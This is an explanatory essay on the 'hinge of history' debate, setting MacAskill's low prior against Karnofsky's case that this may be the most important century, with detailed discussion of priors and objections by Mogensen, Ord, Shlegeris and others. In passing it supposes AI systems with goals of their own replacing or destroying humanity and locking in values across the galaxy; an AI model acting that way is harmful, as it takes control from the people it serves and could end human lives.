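# Is this the most important century? Karnofsky's case and MacAskill's low prior

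## What do MacAskill and Karnofsky each claim about our time?

The "hinge of history" debate is about whether people alive today have an exceptional chance to shape the whole future of civilization. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), argued in 2019 and 2020 that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people who will ever live. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century ever, mainly because of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

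### Parfit's remark and two worldviews behind it

The phrase comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He had already written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these remarks. Parfit thought that technology is giving us fast-growing power over our surroundings and ourselves, that we will survive our most dangerous period if we act wisely for a few centuries, and that our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, only we can start a galaxy-wide civilization, and we could also end it. Parfit mostly asserted the claim, and the one argument for it that MacAskill found, in the same talk, is that humanity is most exposed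 while everyone lives on a single planet.

MacAskill describes two worldviews that could support Parfit's claim. One is the time of perils, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, extinction risk has been unusually high since the invention of nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens will soon add to it, and it will fall to a very low level once our wisdom catches up with our technology or we have settled other planets. The case for our time's importance depends on this later fall as much as on the present danger, because if the risk stays high indefinitely, we probably have no long future to protect, and if it rises further, some later generation has the more important job. People must also be able to reduce the risk, or it doesn't affect what anyone should do.

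The other worldview is value lock-in, the idea that a coming technology will let whoever holds power at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. In its best-known version, from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI improves its own intelligence, perhaps overtaking all of humanity combined within days or weeks. The AI's goals, or those of the people who control it, then determine what happens to every resource within reach.

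Both worldviews assume longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal. Someone who cares only about the next fifty years has little reason to compare this century with one a million years away.

### Some terms from probability

A *prior* is the probability you give to a claim before you take a body of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability you give it afterwards. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The three fit together most simply as odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

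posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose your kitchen catches fire on one evening in a thousand, so that the prior odds of a fire tonight are 1 to 999. The smoke alarm always sounds in a fire, and burnt toast sets it off on one in fifty of the other evenings. When it sounds, the Bayes factor is 50 and the posterior odds are 50 to 999, a probability of just under 5%. The alarm is good evidence, and toast is still much the likelier explanation. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter attaches the name "Bayes factor" to the posterior odds. That is a slip, and his calculations use the standard sense.)

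Taking the *outside view* means judging a case by how often things of its kind occur, before looking at its details. The *inside view* starts from the details and the mechanism. In the kitchen example, the outside view is the figure of one evening in a thousand, and the inside view is going to look at the stove. MacAskill's skepticism about our time comes from the outside view. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he summed it up by saying that we could have lived at any time, so it would be a remarkable stroke of luck to live at the crucial one. He also said that inside-view reasoning had led to better predictions since he wrote, on matters such as the coronavirus and AI progress, so his earlier texts no longer fully reflect his opinion.

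### MacAskill's claim

MacAskill (2019) made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2019, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford released a working paper in September 2020, which Oxford University Press published in 2022 as a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, a volume on Parfit's legacy. The forum post was about whether we live at the most influential time ever, usually with a century as the unit, but by the time the chapter appeared, the claim was about influential people.

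The central concept is *influentialness*. MacAskill introduced it in 2019 with a thought experiment in which you give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist, who must spend it on direct work, and you choose the period in which the altruist lives. The period you would choose is the more influential one. In the chapter, MacAskill defines influentialness as the expected good that one can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly. He ties this to a model by Philip Trammell, in which the good that philanthropy does at a time depends on how much philanthropists spend, how quickly further spending becomes less effective, and influentialness, which is a scale factor for the opportunities then available.

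Influence in MacAskill's sense is different from how much happens in a period. He suggests that the twentieth century could have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, while a single altruist could have done more in the seventeenth because only a fifth as many people were alive. Influence also depends on what someone could do in expectation, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics counts as highly influential, even if they chose not to.

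MacAskill ranks people because he wants the answer to guide action. Even if the present offers the best opportunities of all time, a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic can't take them, so a ranking of centuries doesn't help that farmer decide what to do. Centuries are also too coarse a unit for deciding when to spend, because an altruist alive today has a reason to save for the best moment whether it is a hundred years away or a thousand. The definition favors acting at once only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times after our deaths.

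Knowledge counts because resources do little expected good if the person holding them cannot tell how to use them. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could set the course of the entire human future but has no way of knowing it. He calls that moment "pivotal" but not influential. Later generations could therefore be more influential than we are, even with worse opportunities, if they understand science and ethics better. We make this comparison using our own probabilities. If you think you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, and that some future person has an 80% chance of using it equally well, you should pass it on, even if doing so loses up to a fifth of the value of a success.

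The definition leaves out investing because money compounds. An earlier generation could always invest its resources and pass on a larger sum to whichever later generation had the best use for it. If that counted, earlier people would almost automatically score higher, and the measure could not help anyone decide between spending and saving. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment.

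The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects to that extension in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill treats shaping the values of one's time, for instance through religious institutions in 1600, as a direct opportunity, but treats recruiting altruists as investment. It is hard to see why the two should be classified differently. MacAskill also can't define investing as spending for the sake of the distant future, because everything a longtermist wants to do would then count as investment, and there would be no choice to make between spending and investing. The objection doesn't affect clear cases, such as a savings account, which is an investment, or a vaccine laboratory, which is not. But much of what longtermists fund lies between the two.

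MacAskill then states the hinge of history claim (HH), that "We are among the very most influential people ever". The claim includes the assumption that the total population, past and future, is enormous. He leaves "very most" vague but suggests the top million as one way to make it exact. He thinks HH is quite unlikely, mainly because so many future people could be among the most influential instead. He also considers a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years, which he finds more plausible but still unlikely.

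HH is bolder than anything Parfit wrote, as MacAskill acknowledges. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries and said that humanity would survive them if it acted wisely. HH concerns people alive today and entails that humanity survives, since it is true only if the astronomical number of people actually come to exist. Mogensen points out that this has an odd consequence. If we knew HH to be true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction this century would be less urgent. For Parfit, the hinge was the period in which preventing extinction is most urgent. MacAskill would presumably reply that Parfit accepted a conditional version, on which we are among the most influential people ever if civilization gets through the next few centuries. Anyone who accepts that and thinks survival reasonably likely should give HH a substantial probability. MacAskill guesses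 that Parfit's would have been above 10%.

### Karnofsky's claim

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, and served as its CEO and later co-CEO, according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky* page. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he explained that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions based on his claim about this century, but the reasoning was in conversations and private documents that skeptics couldn't examine. He wrote a series of blog posts to make that reasoning public.

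In "Some additional detail on what I mean by 'most important century'", an appendix to the collected Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky gives the phrase two meanings. Both depend on the arrival of something like PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

In the first meaning, this is the most important century for humans as we know them, because civilization either ends or changes so much that they are no longer the main force in world events. Digital people (computer simulations of human minds) or AI systems with their own objectives might take their place. This century would then be humanity's best chance to influence what comes next. Earlier centuries also affected the outcome, but Karnofsky discounts them because nobody could have predicted how. If something like PASTA arrives this century,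 he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that this century is the most important in this sense.

The second meaning is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. In this scenario, whatever takes over from us builds highly stable civilizations with locked-in values, these civilizations fill the galaxy for billions of years, and enough of the locking-in happens before 2100. Karnofsky puts the probability of this at 25% or more, again assuming PASTA arrives, but warns that the figure is only a rough indication.

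To get unconditional probabilities one needs a forecast for the AI itself. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gave a two-thirds chance in 2021 that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future, would arrive by 2100. The rest is multiplication:

- First meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%.
- Second meaning: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%.

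Karnofsky rounds these to "15-30%". The two ends of that range are estimates for different claims, roughly 30% for the first meaning and 15% for the second. Both are a little lower than his numbers imply, and he said "at least" for the conditional probabilities, so they are best read as minimums.

Karnofsky does not insist that this is literally the most important century. In the same appendix, he calls the phrase "most important century" largely a wake-up call, and writes that the series would still be right in spirit if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. The comparison with later times matters more to MacAskill, because he thinks an altruist has a reason to save if a more influential time lies ahead and we can get resources to it, however influential the present may be.

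### How the claims differ

| | MacAskill's HH | Karnofsky's "most important century" |
|---|---|---|
| What he ranks | People | Centuries |
| By what measure | Expected good per unit of resources spent directly | Total stakes, and the chance to shape the outcome |
| Against what | Everyone who will ever live, in a vast future | All centuries: for humans as we know them (first meaning) or for all intelligent life in the galaxy (second) |
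| If civilization ends this century | HH is false | The first meaning can still be true |
| His verdict | Quite unlikely | About 30% (first meaning) and 15% (second) |

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose PASTA arrives in 2090 and digital people run the world within ten years. Karnofsky's claim is then true in its first sense. Suppose also that nobody in the 2020s could tell which research or laws would help, but that in 2090 a few well-placed engineers, not yet born, could easily change the result. Those engineers would be far more influential than we are. If civilization later fills the galaxy with people who have similar opportunities, HH is false.

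Suppose that transformative AI is five hundred years away, and that a cheap, neglected program against engineered pathogens would remove a real chance of extinction today. The people able to pay for it might well be among the million most influential who ever live. Suppose also that the handover from humans to something else comes in the 2500s, when governments already spend trillions on managing it and additional resources make hardly any difference. HH would then be true, and Karnofsky's claim about our century would be false in both of its meanings.

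The claims overlap most on value lock-in. If AI fixes the values of a galactic civilization this century, and altruists alive now understand enough to influence which values it fixes, then this century fits both men's descriptions. MacAskill's case against HH therefore challenges Karnofsky's claim in its second meaning. It bears less on the first meaning, which compares this century only with the other centuries of ordinary human history.

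Most of Karnofsky's series is not a reply to MacAskill. "Some additional detail" does not mention him. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* addresses the worry that the odds of living at such a significant time are tiny, but Karnofsky presents this as the doubt that had kept him skeptical for years and names no opponent. He replies to MacAskill explicitly in *Forecasting transformative AI*, subtitled "what's the burden of proof?", published on August 17, 2021. There he cites the hinge of history paper by title and notes in a footnote that it deals with the most important people, while he deals with centuries. The two had been discussing the subject well before then: MacAskill lists Karnofsky among the people who most influenced the paper.

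## Why does MacAskill start from such low odds, and is he right to?

MacAskill's main case against HH is a base-rate argument. Before looking at anything particular about our time, he asks how likely any given person is to be among the most influential people ever. The answer depends on how many people will ever live, which nobody knows, and most of the dispute is about how to handle that uncertainty.

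### The calculation

MacAskill's argument rests on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that, before considering other evidence, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who ever live. He believes that most philosophers who work on such questions accept it in some form. Under this rule, your prior probability of being among the m people with the most of some quality in a population of n is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot's prior probability of being among the 100 funniest there is 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000. MacAskill applies the same rule to influence.

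He then needs a value for n. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, far fewer than now, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If our descendants also settle 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total reaches a trillion trillion. Some eight billion other galaxies are within reach too. The prior for being among the million most influential people is then:

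- out of a trillion trillion people: 10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a million trillion
- out of a hundred trillion people: 10⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million

MacAskill compares the first figure to dealing three royal flushes in a row and the second to winning the lottery. He doesn't mind which figure is closer to the truth, as long as the population is astronomical.

### Why this is not the doomsday argument

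The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, also treats you as a random human. It uses your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, to predict how many people will come after you. To illustrate the argument, Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, supposes that either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. A random human is a thousand times more likely to have exactly that rank if the total is 100 billion. Someone who began 95% confident in the larger total should therefore end up about 98% confident in the smaller one, and expect humanity to die out soon.

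Few people accept that conclusion. One way to avoid it is to add the Self-Indication Assumption, a second rule under which your existence favors hypotheses with more people, in proportion to their number. This makes the larger total a thousand times more likely at the outset, which exactly cancels the shift from your birth rank.

MacAskill accepts this second rule and points out that his argument still works under it. In the doomsday argument, you infer the size of the population from your place in it, whereas MacAskill takes the size as given and asks how likely you are to rank near the top. If you knew that a trillion trillion people would live, there would be no population size left to infer, but your prior for being in the top million would still be one in a million trillion.

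### When nobody knows how long the future is

In practice we don't know the size of the population, and Mogensen objects that HH takes for granted the vast future that Parfit thought was in doubt. He suggests revising HH to claim that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction can accept. But MacAskill's argument doesn't work against the revised claim.

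Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, counted in millions. If you knew that N was n, your prior for being among the million most influential of them would be 1/n. If you don't know, you have to average this chance over the possible values of N, giving each its probability:

P(top million) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

Here E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. E(1/N) can be very different from 1/E(N), which averages the population first and then divides. Suppose you live in a town that is equally likely to have 10 residents or 1,000. The average is 505, and one in 505 is about 0.2%. But your chance of being the funniest resident is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000, or about 5%. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that the town is small, which adds little to the average population.

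In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% probability that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, N is 7,700, so this possibility contributes 1/10 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. The other possibilities can only add to this, however many people they contain, so the prior is at least about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

Mogensen credits William Kiely with a similar point, made in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* MacAskill had assumed a 0.01% chance that civilization lasts a trillion years, calculated an expected lifespan of a million centuries, and set the prior for our century at one in a million. Kiely replied that the prior for this being the most influential century from now on can't be lower than the chance that it is the last one, because if no centuries follow this one, none can be more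 influential. In one of his models, civilization has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly a thousand centuries. The correct prior is then 10.09%, while MacAskill's method gives 0.11%. MacAskill answered, "I think I messed up this bit."

Counting past people does not justify such low odds. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential people of all time is at most 1 in 100,000. In Mogensen's example, this would lower the answer to about one in a million, still twelve orders of magnitude above MacAskill's. In any case, as Mogensen points out, we can't pass money to the dead, and MacAskill thinks we are more influential than they were.

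The Self-Indication Assumption doesn't help either. It weights each possible population by its size, so for someone with no idea when they lived, it would make the prior exactly 1/E(N). But we know that we belong to the present generation, and a random person is more likely to belong to it if few people come later. The two effects cancel, so the prior is still E(1/N).

MacAskill has a better answer, which he added to the forum post in March 2020. He explained that he meant the figure of 1/n to be conditional on civilization lasting n centuries. He wanted to test the joint claim that we live at the most influential time *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. HH has the same form. Almost all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which the present generation is the last, and in that case HH is false. The probability that the future is vast and that we are also in its top million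 is 90% of one in a million trillion, close to what MacAskill said. It is also fair to test the joint claim, since people who believe in the time of perils or in value lock-in think it is probably true if we act wisely.

This answer makes the low figure much less useful for deciding what to do. One person might reject HH because they expect extinction within decades, and another because they expect a long future in which our generation is nothing special. Both give HH a tiny probability, but only the first thinks there is an emergency. MacAskill defended the joint claim by arguing that longtermists should concentrate on possible futures with many people, because being the most influential person in a small population matters much less. Kiely objected that a population may be small because its members failed to prevent a disaster. They had the power to bring about a vast future, so they were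 highly influential by MacAskill's own definition, even though they didn't use that power. Kiely is right. MacAskill's prior is reasonable for HH if influence is equally likely to fall to anyone, but it is not a prior for how much good we can do now.

### Is it stranger to be influential or to be early?

In a 2020 reply to MacAskill, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that MacAskill's numbers implied an extinction risk of less than one in a billion per century. He later acknowledged that this criticism applied only to the forum post before its revision. His main objection, which also applies to the chapter, is that MacAskill treats our influence as the great coincidence, when most of the coincidence is that we live so early.

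About 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Anyone who expects a vast future already accepts that we are this improbably early. Shlegeris estimates that roughly a tenth of the people born so far are alive today. If the most influential century falls within the first 100 billion lives, living in it is therefore only about ten times as surprising as living this early.

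Shlegeris also gives reasons to expect early times to be influential, regardless of who lives in them. Most are the same reasons given for expecting a time of perils. He adds that once civilization has spread to regions of space that can never interact again, no single disaster can destroy it.

Being early explains much of the improbability, though less for HH than for a claim about centuries. It accounts for thirteen of the eighteen orders of magnitude in MacAskill's figure. The other five remain because a million people out of the first 100 billion is 1 in 100,000. Ordinary facts may account for some of those five. For example, MacAskill remarked in the forum comments that not many people are even trying to influence the long-run future.

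Shlegeris did not conclude that HH is likely. If being early is the improbable part, we should doubt that we are early. We know roughly how many people came before us but not how many will come after, and there may be few. Or we may be in a simulation and wrong about when we live. A later civilization could run so many detailed computer models of its past that most people who seem to live in the twenty-first century would be inside one.

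The inference to a short future is the doomsday argument, which the Self-Indication Assumption blocks. Mogensen argues that the assumption doesn't block a second version, which starts from our importance instead of our birth rank. Suppose 10 billion people live through the time of perils and nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of a total of 100 billion people but only 0.01% of 100 trillion, so learning that you are one of them favors the smaller total by a factor of a thousand. Mogensen holds that the Self-Indication Assumption can't cancel this shift, because the evidence of where and when you live has already offset its preference for larger totals. But on these numbers, once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the important 10 billion is 10% whichever total is correct, so learning that you are important favors neither. MacAskill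 can therefore resist both versions, while someone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption has to face them.

For that person, the case for acting depends on why the future would be short. If the danger is high now but we can reduce it, there is more reason to act. If the risk stays at 15% per century forever, humanity will more likely than not be gone within 450 years, and almost certainly within 3,000, so preventing one disaster gains little. Mogensen leans toward a third possibility, that we can do almost nothing about the risk, which would make us unimportant and remove most of the reason to act.

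The simulation hypothesis also weakens the case, since people in a simulation probably have no long future to protect. The researcher Carl Shulman answered this in the forum comments with an example that uses invented numbers. In it, the real people at the hinge of history can influence 10⁶⁰ future people, and later civilizations simulate their lives 10⁵⁰ times, with no effect on anything outside the simulation. You are then almost certainly one of the copies, but with one chance in 10⁵⁰ of being the original, you still influence ten billion people in expectation. So we could be nearly sure of living in a simulation and still have good reason to act as if we don't.

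Shlegeris's reasoning doesn't favor waiting either. Money compounds, so living early would also give us an exceptional opportunity to save, and a prior against our having exceptional opportunities counts against that one too.

### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and another founder of effective altruism, thinks MacAskill shouldn't start from a uniform prior. In a comment on the forum post, he argued that when a range of possibilities extends indefinitely into the future, the prior should be lower for later times. This is especially so for extinction and value lock-in, because once either has happened, no later century can be the decisive one.

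Suppose that such an event has the same chance of happening in every century, given that it hasn't happened yet, but that we have no idea what the chance is. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a rule known as Laplace's law of succession gives the probability that the event happens in the next period, after n periods without it:

1 / (n + 2)

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1 and gives 1 / (2n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000 by the first formula and 1 in 4,000 by the second. Ord argues that we should measure history in lives instead of years. He estimates that a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. That raises the chance to 5% or 2.5%.

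In a footnote to the chapter, MacAskill calls this proposal a red herring. One of his complaints is that the answer depends heavily on where you start counting. In the forum exchange, he listed the beginning of the information age, the origin of our species and the origin of mammals as possible starting points. Ord replied that counting lives makes the start date matter less, because early human populations were small.

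MacAskill also objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". Under Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would be 50% confident of being the strongest person of all time, even knowing that billions would follow. The rule's probabilities also don't add up to 1 when they should. If there will be exactly three people, it gives only a 3/4 chance that one of them is the most influential. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for such qualities when the size of the population is known. Ord has a point about influence, because a very funny person doesn't stop anyone from being funnier later, but extinction or lock-in does stop later people from deciding the future.

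MacAskill also objects that Ord's prior implies the decisive event has very probably happened already, and this objection is harder to answer. Counting in centuries, Ord put the chance of reaching the present without such an event at 1 in 2,001. He conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior", but didn't think it was enough to rule the prior out.

Ord and MacAskill disagree largely because they assign priors to different claims. Ord's 5% is the chance that a decisive event happens this century, and that event could be extinction, which would make HH false. Ord also accepts that, given a vast future, we have only a one in a million chance of being among the first millionth of all people. His 5% therefore doesn't refute MacAskill's figure for HH.

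Ord's more modest point, that the prior should favor earlier people, still holds. MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to treat this as evidence rather than include it in the prior. The final probability is the same either way, provided that we count it only once. MacAskill also admitted in the forum comments that if we are unsure how to set the prior, models that give weight to how early we are will far outweigh his uniform one.

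As a rough calculation, suppose the future is vast and there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion. We know that we are in that group. Even if everyone in it is equally likely to be among the million, each of us has at least a one in a million chance (10% of 1 in 100,000). That is still very low, but it is a trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure. The odds are higher still for centuries, which are what Karnofsky ranks. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within those first 100 billion lives, and people alive now account for 5% to 10% of them, the probability that it is ours is between 0.5% and 1%.

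## How does Karnofsky answer the objection?

Karnofsky agrees that a claim like his should arouse suspicion, and he responded in two blog posts in 2021. In July he argued that every view of humanity's long-run future is strange, including the views of people who find his too strange to believe. In August he worked out a prior for his claim and admitted that his own estimate was still far above it.

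### Three views of the galaxy's future

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky starts with his own view that AI could set off an explosion of productivity before 2100 and bring civilization close to the limits of technology. Our descendants could then send out spacecraft that mine materials, build robots and computers, and found settlements powered by other stars. Whoever ran the process might also fix the settlements' values for billions of years. For example, if the settlers were digital people in virtual environments, the designers could program an environment to reset whenever a particular religion lost its dominance.

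To show how odd this is, he draws the galaxy's history on a timeline. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Spreading across the Milky Way at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years, which he thinks is probably a large overestimate. On his view, we live at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and our star, out of hundreds of billions, is the one whose inhabitants populate it.

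Someone with the view he calls "conservative" agrees that this will happen but thinks it will take much longer. It might take 500 years, which is five to ten times as long as people have been building computers. Or civilizations might collapse and recover many times, so that it takes 100,000 years, ten times the age of human civilization. Neither delay is visible on the timeline. If the chart is 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers about ten million years, so 100,000 years is a hundredth of a pixel. The conservative still believes that we are among the tiny fraction of people who live just before the galaxy fills up.

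The "skeptical" view is that humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, or nobody may want to do it. Humanity may destroy itself first, aliens may stop us, or we may be living in a simulation. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, so he objects only to near-certainty. Anyone nearly certain that we will never expand must be extremely confident about the limits of technology, the choices people will make over many thousands of years, or the inevitability of extinction. Even if an AI with goals of its own destroyed us, it could spread through the galaxy in our place, and how we handled AI this century would still matter for billions of years.

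Karnofsky thinks every view is strange because our situation is strange. Expansion through space looks feasible, yet the galaxy looks empty. This is close to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials when so many stars could have produced them. Karnofsky would have found it less strange to be born into a crowded galaxy with a long recorded history, or into a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. He favors the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, because the origin of life or the evolution of brains is so unlikely. Our species would then already have passed the hardest steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, because they would suggest that something stops species like ours from spreading and will stop us too.

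### Does this help a claim about one century?

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubted this argument in the forum comments on Karnofsky's post. He read the post as a reply to MacAskill's warning that, when people seem to live at the hinge of history, faulty reasoning is a more likely explanation than the hinge itself. The strength of that warning depends on how often people reason badly about their place in history, and on how often good and bad reasoning each lead to the belief that the hinge is now. Garfinkel couldn't see how the strangeness of other futures changes any of these rates. People are also more tempted to believe in a great event in their own lifetime than in one 100,000 years away.

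Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the conservative view is harder to defend than it looks, because those who hold it already accept that we live at a wildly improbable time and must also suppose that the case for this century contains a mistake. He argued that they would do better to look for the mistake in the earlier assumption that humanity can reach the stars at all than in forecasts about AI.

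Garfinkel then reworked the argument with numbers. He suggested that obvious facts about our situation might justify a 20% chance that the hinge of history falls within the next 10,000 years. If it does, there is perhaps a 1 in 100 chance that it falls in this century, so the overall chance for this century is 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. Karnofsky said this sounded right. He also granted that in one sense the conservative view is "significantly less 'wild'" than his own, though he didn't think the difference should impose "an inordinate burden of proof".

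That fairly describes what the argument achieves. It raises the odds enormously, but the next 10,000 years contain 100 centuries, and the argument doesn't single out this one. The timeline can't do so either, because each of its pixels covers 100,000 centuries.

### From one in ten million to one in a thousand

In his August post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats "that's too wild" as an appeal to a prior. When a founder predicts that their startup will be the next Google, we can doubt it without finding a flaw in the business plan, because so many startups exist and hardly any of them turn out like Google. The founder has to explain what makes this one different. Karnofsky then goes through several priors for the most important century:

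- Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.
- If civilization lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the prior is below 1 in 10 million.
- If we will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century of the launch. A 10% chance of a launch within 100 centuries gives the same figure.

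Moving to the launch of a galactic civilization raises the prior ten-thousandfold. Karnofsky justifies this partly by how early we are, as Shlegeris also pointed out. He adds that for most of the past there were few humans and their technology barely improved, whereas civilization has gone from its beginnings to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years. The version with 1,000 centuries sets the prior too high, because giving each century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one with the launch makes the launch certain, and in July he had put more than 50% on it never happening. The 10% version doesn't have this problem.

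You can get almost the same figure from MacAskill's reasoning. He writes that if you think it even 10% likely that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to our being in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% equally among a hundred centuries gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance. So before considering the details of AI, he and Karnofsky are not far apart on how likely a given century is to be the most important.

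Karnofsky admits that a gap of about 100 times remains between this prior and his own estimates. This somewhat understates the gap, since his estimates of 15% and 30% are 150 and 300 times the prior of 1 in 1,000. The 15% is the better comparison because it is his estimate for the claim about a galactic civilization.

He also lists signs that this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history combined, and science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before. Growth can't continue at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. MacAskill gives a similar calculation, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. If the economy grew by only 2% a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

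These signs are partly the same evidence counted twice, since fast progress is already a reason to expect a launch within 100,000 years. They also apply to a period much longer than a century. If growth like ours began two centuries ago and could last another 80 centuries, ours is one of 82 such centuries. Even if the most important century were certain to be one of these, dividing the probability equally among them would give ours a chance of just over 1%.

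Two bloggers had a similar dispute in 2024. Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argued that a life of 100 years covers only 0.033% of the 300,000 years he allows our species (he mistakenly wrote 0.33%), so anyone who claims to live in a specially important period needs extraordinary evidence. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this calculation works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year. Great playwrights, he argued, are more likely to appear when more people are alive, and 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. For inventions, he thinks the best measure is technological and economic change. He estimates that about 15% of all such change so far, in proportional terms, has happened during deBoer's lifetime. Since changes as large as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions have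 happened twice, he puts the prior for another one in a lifetime at about 30%.

Alexander's argument is a good answer to deBoer, who doubts that any civilization-altering change is near. It is weaker against MacAskill, because Alexander compares our time with past centuries, while MacAskill's objection is about future ones.

### A prior for AI alone

Karnofsky also uses a prior that doesn't involve counting centuries, from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors." Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much effort people have put into building AI and whether they have succeeded. Davidson asks what this person should predict.

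The method extends the rule of succession that Ord applied to the hinge of history. After 65 years without success, the plain rule gives a 15/81 chance (about 19%) of success in the next 15 years. Davidson's adapted version gives lower figures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially any intellectual work a human can.

| By | Davidson's best guess for AGI | Davidson's range | Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI |
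|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% | more than 10% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% | about 50% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% | about two-thirds |

All these estimates date from 2021, and Davidson's deliberately ignore what AI systems could already do. They are fairly high because AI research is so young that the coming decades will account for a large share of all the work done on it up to then. Davidson found that this holds even if the research is assumed to have begun with civilization, as long as one measures it by researchers' time or computing power instead of years. Karnofsky concludes that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few decades.

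Replacing the two-thirds in Karnofsky's multiplication with Davidson's 20% gives a 20% × 1/4 = 5% chance that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. That is fifty times the 1 in 1,000 that comes from counting centuries. Anyone who accepts both Davidson's forecast and the 1 in 1,000 prior must believe that AGI, if it arrives this century, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of making the century the most important one, whereas Karnofsky puts that chance at at least 1 in 4. A critic who accepts the forecast should therefore challenge the step from AGI to a locked-in galactic civilization, which Davidson's method provides no evidence about.

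The choice of prior also determines how strong the specific evidence about AI has to be. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that the passages about how strange our time is only answer an objection, and that given them, the claim about AI is "only a moderate quantitative update". That description fits a rise from 5% to his 17%, but not one from 0.1%.

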